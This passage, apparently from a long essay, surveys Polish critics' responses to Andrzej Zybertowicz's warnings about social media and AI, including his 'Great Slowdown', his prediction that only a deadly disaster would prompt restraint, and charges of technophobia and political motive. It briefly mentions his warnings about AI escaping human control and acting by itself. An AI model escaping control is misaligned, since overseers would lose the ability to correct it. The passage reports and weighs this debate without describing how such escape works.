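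Rosińska also writes that Zybertowicz pays little attention to the fact that taking a teenager off social media today is like sentencing them to banishment, because it cuts them off from their peers. She makes this point in a passage about Christian communities, not as an objection to the Great Slowdown, but it is a real difficulty for the offline enclaves he recommended in his interview with Domarecki. If one family acts alone, its child is isolated and the family gains only part of the benefit. If every family in the class acts together, the isolation largely disappears, because the friends are offline too. Rosińska therefore puts more hope in whole communities with their own peer groups and support for parents, like the Christian settlements that the American writer Rod Dreher proposes. She then asks how anyone would persuade the Church's own members. States in a technological race are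 in much the same position as the parents, since each would lose by stopping alone, but they have no equivalent of a school meeting where they could agree to stop together.

Her last criticism is that the one thing missing from the book is concrete guidance. She writes that it isn't enough to say things are bad and leave it there, and she hopes for a sequel that would tell individuals and society what to do.

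By contrast, Krzysztof Kotowicz, a theologian who reviewed the same book for the news site miedziowefakty.pl, thought that Zybertowicz set out the remedy "with academic precision" in the final chapter. The two reviewers are probably looking for different things. According to Rosińska, the chapter is about conscience, which Zybertowicz regards as a diagnostic and warning device built into the human mind, and which he hopes people can reawaken, partly by relying more on the intuitive right half of the brain. A reader who wants moral direction may find this precise enough, but it includes no steps that a minister or the head of a laboratory could take right away.

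Zybertowicz later called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which partly provides the concrete steps Rosińska wanted. But when Wójcik-Brzezińska asked him in 2025 whether the world could regulate AI, he answered that this always depends on political will. He didn't explain where that will would come from, a question he had earlier answered much more pessimistically.

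### Waiting for a disaster

In a passage of *Cyber kontra real* that Rosińska quotes, Zybertowicz says that humanity is not "enlightened" enough to agree on the Great Slowdown through scientific analysis and open democratic negotiation. He says somebody would first have to use AI to set off "some irresponsible little war" that killed a larger share of citizens than the coronavirus did, which he puts loosely at half a percent or less. Half a percent of Poland's roughly 38 million people is 190,000, so he has in mind a disaster that would kill hundreds of thousands in a country of that size. He expects that people would only then sober up and think practically about a deep change of course.

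He means this as a prediction. The passage in the book reads as a condition he regrets, although it can sound like a wish when Michalewski paraphrases him as saying in the 2024 talk that a catastrophe "neither too strong nor too weak" is needed. Zybertowicz repeats the point in his essay on the twenty-first century. The hopeful scenario there requires people to break through disinformation, lobbying, polarisation and many vested interests, and he writes that rational argument cannot do this but shocks with millions of victims might. Since he gives the scenario only about a 3% chance, he evidently thinks even the shocks would probably not be enough. He is more pessimistic about his own proposal than Rosińska, who believes that patient persuasion has some chance.

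The prediction has some historical support. Governments banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925, after it had killed soldiers in the trenches, and founded the International Atomic Energy Agency twelve years after Hiroshima. But in both cases the cause of the deaths was clear. If AI helped to start a war, its role would be much harder to identify, and each side would have good reason to blame the other. Zybertowicz should expect this, since he holds that institutions can no longer diagnose what is happening to them. He does not explain why they would identify the cause correctly after a worse shock.

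They might also draw the wrong lesson. In the scenario he considers most likely, the United States and other countries use security as a pretext to adopt China's methods of digital control. A frightening attack would give them that pretext, so the disaster that is supposed to lead to the Great Slowdown could just as easily lead to the digital authoritarianism he fears.

Michalewski criticizes the prediction on different grounds, calling it very naive. He argues that hardly a century has passed without a catastrophe of this middling size, in the form of wars that have killed millions. In his view, these wars have taught humanity nothing, since new ones break out whenever some madman in power decides to start one.

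This is too broad as a reply to Zybertowicz. Wars have not taught people to stop fighting, but he claims only that a disaster caused by a particular technology could lead them to restrain that technology. Michalewski's own example of a safeguard, the abandonment of chemical weapons, suggests that this can happen. If armies learned from using gas that nobody could control where it went, they did learn something from war, though incompletely, because some governments have used gas since.

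The objection is a bigger problem for Michalewski's own trust in the instinct of self-preservation. If millions of deaths have not made humanity wiser about war, it is hard to see why danger would make it careful about AI. He could reconcile the two claims by distinguishing accidents from conflicts. People who handle a deadly virus in a laboratory are usually careful because they would be among the first to die. Rulers who start wars mostly expect others to die, and they fear falling behind a rival more than they fear the weapon. Some of the danger from AI resembles the laboratory case, but Zybertowicz worries most about the race, in which companies and states press on because the others do. Michalewski's own reading of history gives no reason to expect self-preservation to restrain that race.

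If argument cannot bring about the slowdown, it is unclear why Zybertowicz goes on writing. In September 2026 Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz were still insisting that people must repeat the warning about the technological race "ad nauseam". The essay suggests a reason. In its hopeful scenario, the shock discredits techno-enthusiasm, and a school of "objective diagnosis" then persuades decision-makers to regulate. His warnings would prepare that diagnosis for the time when people are willing to listen. This is a sensible role for warnings that go unheeded, but it makes Rosińska's complaint more pressing. Frightened governments act within weeks and tend to adopt whatever plan already exists, so a diagnosis without concrete steps would leave somebody else to write that plan.

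## Charges of technophobia and political motive

Whether frightened officials would accept a diagnosis from Zybertowicz depends partly on what they think of him. Critics have called him a pessimist and compared him to a preacher, and he in turn has questioned whose interests techno-enthusiasts serve. Most of these remarks are a sentence or two long and appear within arguments about something else, so they are easy to overinterpret.

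### Fear of technology

The word "technophobe" rarely appears in his critics' writing. Michalewski speaks of techno-pessimists. Halina Rarot of Lublin University of Technology, in *Technorealizm wobec społecznych konsekwencji techniki* (2024), calls Zybertowicz a technosceptic, which she treats as a synonym for techno-pessimist. She defends a middle position called technorealism. She contrasts Zybertowicz and his 2015 co-authors with the American political theorist Langdon Winner, who wants critics to treat technology as theatre critics treat a play, pointing out its weaknesses without trying to close the show. She writes that Zybertowicz's Toruń team sees neuroscience as leading to the destruction of humanity and therefore wants to slow dangerous processes or redirect them.

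Her middle position leaves more room for a slowdown than this contrast suggests. She credits realists with the treaties that limited nuclear weapons, and writes that in this century they may have to negotiate to reject or slow many digital technologies, including AI. She also counts the American historian Lewis Mumford as a balanced critic until the mid-1960s, although she says he already thought in 1934 that technology had to slow down. So Zybertowicz must be a pessimist because of how much he wants to slow and how little good he expects from the rest, not simply because he wants a slowdown.

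Zybertowicz does not seem to fear technology as such, though he sometimes writes as if innovation itself were the enemy and told Domarecki that people must often see it as a curse. In the hopeful scenario of his essay on the twenty-first century, he allows for genetic treatments for disease, widely available "biohacking" (do-it-yourself modification of the body), strictly regulated virtual worlds where civilisations talk to one another, and a corrected AI that helps with long-term forecasts. He also takes some pride in Polish digitisation in *Cyber kontra real*. Rosińska quotes him saying that it surprises the Germans, who asked after deadly floods why they had no text alerts like those a Polish government centre sends out.

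Rosińska goes further and argues that Zybertowicz only seems to be a technosceptic. Her evidence is the book's final chapter, on conscience, which he thinks gives technology a chance of serving people well. She would rather call him an enthusiast for human beings, and wonders whether he is too much of one. Zybertowicz tells his readers that one chapter is an addition and invites them to guess which, and Rosińska guesses this one. If she is right, her defence, though attractive, depends on the chapter that belongs least to the rest of the book. Her defence also concerns what technology could become, whereas his scepticism is mostly about what companies are doing with it now.

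Polish scholarship does contain a more direct charge of phobia, against a whole genre of books. In *Cyberfobia i panika medialna* ("Cyberphobia and Media Panic"), the media scholar Jastrzębski (2020) lists 28 alarming titles about digital life and writes of "learned preachers" and a new generation of "prophets of doom". Zybertowicz's 2015 book is not on the list, though it would fit there. Jastrzębski argues that such panics have returned with new inventions for at least a century, and notes that Plato complained about writing ruining people's memories. He thinks researchers could spend decades proving that violent images harm children while others reasonably denied it, because nobody can measure the effect. He does not accuse the worried scholars of prejudice or bad faith, and concedes that some of their fears may have grounds.

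Jastrzębski's argument applies to Zybertowicz's complaints about shrinking attention and shallow relationships, which resemble Plato's complaints about writing. Zybertowicz would answer that the digital revolution, unlike writing, stops people from seeing what it does to them, but he would have to measure that effect too. The argument has much less force against his warnings about AI escaping control, since a long record of exaggerated fears about readers and viewers is weak evidence of what a machine will do when it acts by itself.

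### Preaching instead of arguing

In the 2024 talk, Zybertowicz claimed that techno-enthusiasm is the most dangerous ideology. Michalewski replies that this makes about as much sense as a priest announcing at Mass that it is evil not to go to church. He says Zybertowicz is proclaiming a belief rather than drawing conclusions from facts, and that his defeatism hampers progress. Michalewski likens this to the Church repeatedly hindering science, but he adds that the Church has also accelerated science many times, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

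The joke works because the priest takes for granted the faith he is defending. Michalewski leaves out Zybertowicz's reason for ranking techno-enthusiasm above other dangers, which is that it hides them. But to justify that ranking, Zybertowicz would have to compare the harm techno-enthusiasm does with the harm done by militant nationalism and religious terrorism, and he doesn't.

His 2025 lecture in Skierniewice, which the member of parliament Paweł Sałek organised, provides better evidence for the charge. Wójcik-Brzezińska reports that he said children "are no longer people" but products of corporate behavioural engineering, and that the algorithms of TikTok and Instagram create "digital zombies". She writes that he proved this by analysing data on falling cognitive skills, but gives none of the data. Her article also repeats the claim that people can now concentrate for eight seconds and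 a goldfish for nine, without making clear whether it came from him. The comparison has circulated for years with no traceable study behind it. Some of the strong language may be the newspaper's rather than his. The newspaper is not a careful record, since an editor's note in the interview printed with the article denies that Demis Hassabis has a Nobel Prize, which he won in 2024.

The article took its headline from Zybertowicz's appeal to cut off the oxygen to techno-enthusiasts. Wójcik-Brzezińska prints the appeal without context, so it is unclear whether he meant their money, audience or reputation. If he meant their audience, the appeal is hard to reconcile with his complaint that they prevent calm discussion. He also said in Skierniewice that there was no more time for debates. Yet according to Magala, Zybertowicz thinks the part of the Enlightenment worth saving is the right of reason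 to question itself, and a public that has stopped debating can't make much use of that right.

In the interview with Zybertowicz and Domarecki, Zybertowicz makes the more troubling remark that many people, perhaps most, either lack the genetic endowment for multi-level thinking and self-reflection or live in surroundings that don't reward it. Together with his belief that only a few individuals can still diagnose the state of civilisation, this lets him explain any disagreement as an inability to see the problem, much as a preacher can explain away doubters. Still, in the same interview he admits that he doesn't know whether liberal democracy is going through a crisis or coming to an end, and fears that nobody has a tested model for telling the two apart. He is more dogmatic when speaking publicly than in conversation, which is fairly common among scholars who become public figures.

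### What Christianity is for

Michalewski's comparison was probably closer than he knew, because religion has a real, if unusual, place in Zybertowicz's argument. Rosińska reports that he calls himself a "Catholic agnostic". He values Christianity chiefly for what it does. In *Cyber kontra real* he describes it as the product of a long cultural evolution that gathered the experience of many generations, some of it never put into words, about what the world is like and where human limits lie. He expects people to find that they can reverse the damage only by acting as communities, and he believes habits of acting together will last only if they have supernatural authority behind them. Christianity also links free will to conscious choice and responsibility, and obliges believers to use their reason prudently.

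Religion was already the subject of one of the 2015 book's two main theses. As Magala summarises it, religion has no monopoly on explaining what is good, but a society without it cannot keep its psychological balance or a minimum of decency. Zybertowicz drew on Hayek, who held that reason grew out of culture and did not design it, and therefore gives people no right to rebuild it at will. The book proposes a "rational choice of the irrational essence of humanity". Magala explains that "irrational" here means whatever resists the ideal of an algorithm that automatically optimises everyone's life, not something perverse. Rarot reads the essence as religious and specifically Christian.

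Choosing an essence is a strange idea, since an essence is normally something a person already has. Rarot's description of Zybertowicz as a constructivist, someone who thinks people make their social reality, may explain it. So may his denial, in Michalewski's paraphrase of the 2024 talk, that human nature exists. If nature doesn't determine what is human, people have to decide what they want to protect, and he recommends drawing on an old tradition to do so.

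A secular reader can reject that recommendation and keep most of the rest. The claims about the speed of change, the business model of social media and the opacity of AI systems do not depend on God, and neither does the international agency he called for in Skierniewice. Only the step from communal habits to supernatural sanction needs religion, and it is the weakest step. The nuclear treaties that Rarot mentions joined governments of different faiths and of none, and they rested on inspection and fear. Adopting a religion because it is useful is also somewhat self-defeating, since much of its usefulness comes from people who think it is true.

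Rejecting the religious part, however, means giving up Christian ideas about the person, which would help to draw up a list of things that nobody should automate. The 2015 book lacks such a list. A secular supporter of the slowdown needs another basis for the list, perhaps human rights or simply what most people say they would hate to lose. Believers may also have doubts. Zybertowicz complains that the Church is failing to understand what new technologies do to people, and Rosińska, who hopes for a Christian renewal, asks whether Christians today are capable of it.

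Zybertowicz said in the talk that AI reverses the biblical message to make the Earth subject to people. Michalewski didn't object to the Bible as an authority, but replied that AI is the best tool yet for that purpose because it can find patterns in data on forests, water and soil that older methods miss.

### Whose interests

According to Michalewski's paraphrase of the talk, Zybertowicz raised the issue of motives first, calling techno-enthusiasts a poorly paid army that helps corporations evade regulation. Michalewski answered that one could use the same rhetoric to call techno-pessimists a poorly paid army of corrupt politicians and interest groups who want to restrict competition. He made this accusation only to show how easy it is to make, and at the end of his article he says that the professor certainly has good intentions.

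Zybertowicz means his version seriously. He writes in his essay that the ideology of techno-enthusiasm serves, among others, Silicon Valley billionaires who promote transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings by technology. But he describes most of its followers as naive. "Poorly paid" also implies this, since enthusiasts who gain almost nothing from the companies are more dupes than paid agents. Calling them dupes is still an insult, but it needs different evidence. He would only need to show that the companies profit from the enthusiasm, which is plausible, and that the enthusiasts haven't thought it through, which he would have to show case by case. Michalewski is a poor example of such an enthusiast, since he answered Zybertowicz point by point.

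A limited search found no critic who links Zybertowicz's technology warnings to his work for presidents from Law and Justice, the conservative party that governed Poland from 2015 to 2023. Some evidence could support a charge that the warnings serve the party. Zybertowicz often gave them under an official title. Dziennik.pl presented him as President Duda's adviser when it reported the moratorium proposal in June 2020, and IPN lists him as the president's voluntary adviser on a panel about AI in Poland at the European Economic Congress. The 2020 interview appeared nine days before the first round of an election in which Duda was a candidate, although it ran in an Italian newspaper, which would be an unlikely way to win Polish votes.

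The most awkward item is a proposal from early 2018, when Zybertowicz called for a "Narrative Safety Machine" that would synchronise the resources available to the state and society (Widera 2018, in *Mabena Concept*). It was meant to improve Poland's communication with the rest of the world and the ruling party's communication with Poles. Widera collected journalists' comments on it from the main Polish news sites, but no documented comment accuses Zybertowicz of contradicting his warnings about technology.

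Such an accusation would be easy to make, because in the digital authoritarianism he fears, AI steers opinion and suppresses criticism, and a state machine for managing the national story could do the same. His later definition, which Rosińska quotes from *Cyber kontra real*, doesn't remove the worry. Under it, a state has narrative security when it can effectively influence what groups outside and inside the country say about it. Those inside would include the opposition and the press. In his defence, a country exposed to Russian disinformation needs some means of answering it, and answering a lie is different from choosing what people see. Including the ruling party is harder to defend, because a party's message to voters is not a matter of state security. Rosińska thinks teaching people to discuss, take responsibility and manage themselves online matters as much as shaping stories about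 Poland.

His technology writings do not read much like party advertising, though. In the 2022 book, published while Law and Justice was in power, he regretted that nobody had effectively reformed the Polish state. Magala places the 2015 book in a left-wing tradition close to the Frankfurt School, the German social theorists whose *Dialectic of Enlightenment* questioned faith in rational progress. Zybertowicz's book cites the Occupy Wall Street activist David Graeber with approval and attacks the tax haven that Jean-Claude Juncker helped create for Apple, Google and IKEA as prime minister of Luxembourg. Magala once held a fellowship in Jürgen Habermas's circle in Frankfurt, so he may notice this resemblance more readily than others. The attack on Juncker, who by then headed the European Commission, could also appeal to a party suspicious of Brussels.

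The influence of a conservative worldview is easier to document. In *Cyber kontra real*, Zybertowicz wonders whether liberal democracy is in crisis because ethnic, cultural and religious diversity has exceeded the right level, and he complains that the "gender revolution" makes everyday life more complex. He also gives excessive complexity as his reason for slowing technology, so a critic could fairly suspect that he dislikes change in general. Michalewski's criticism is political too. When Zybertowicz said that democracies give people only minimal control over those in power, Michalewski replied that control should stay minimal and complained about regulations and officials. He answered as if Zybertowicz had meant rulers controlling business rather than citizens controlling their rulers.

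Even if someone proved that Zybertowicz took up AI to help Law and Justice, social media companies would still earn more the longer people looked at their screens, and engineers would still be unable to trace in detail how their models reach an answer. Readers can check these claims without trusting him. His motive would matter for claims that rest on his judgement alone, such as the 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, because anyone who accepts that number is relying on his honesty as well as his knowledge. Readers who accept Michalewski's assurance that the pessimists' vision is less probable are likewise relying on Michalewski's honesty and knowledge.
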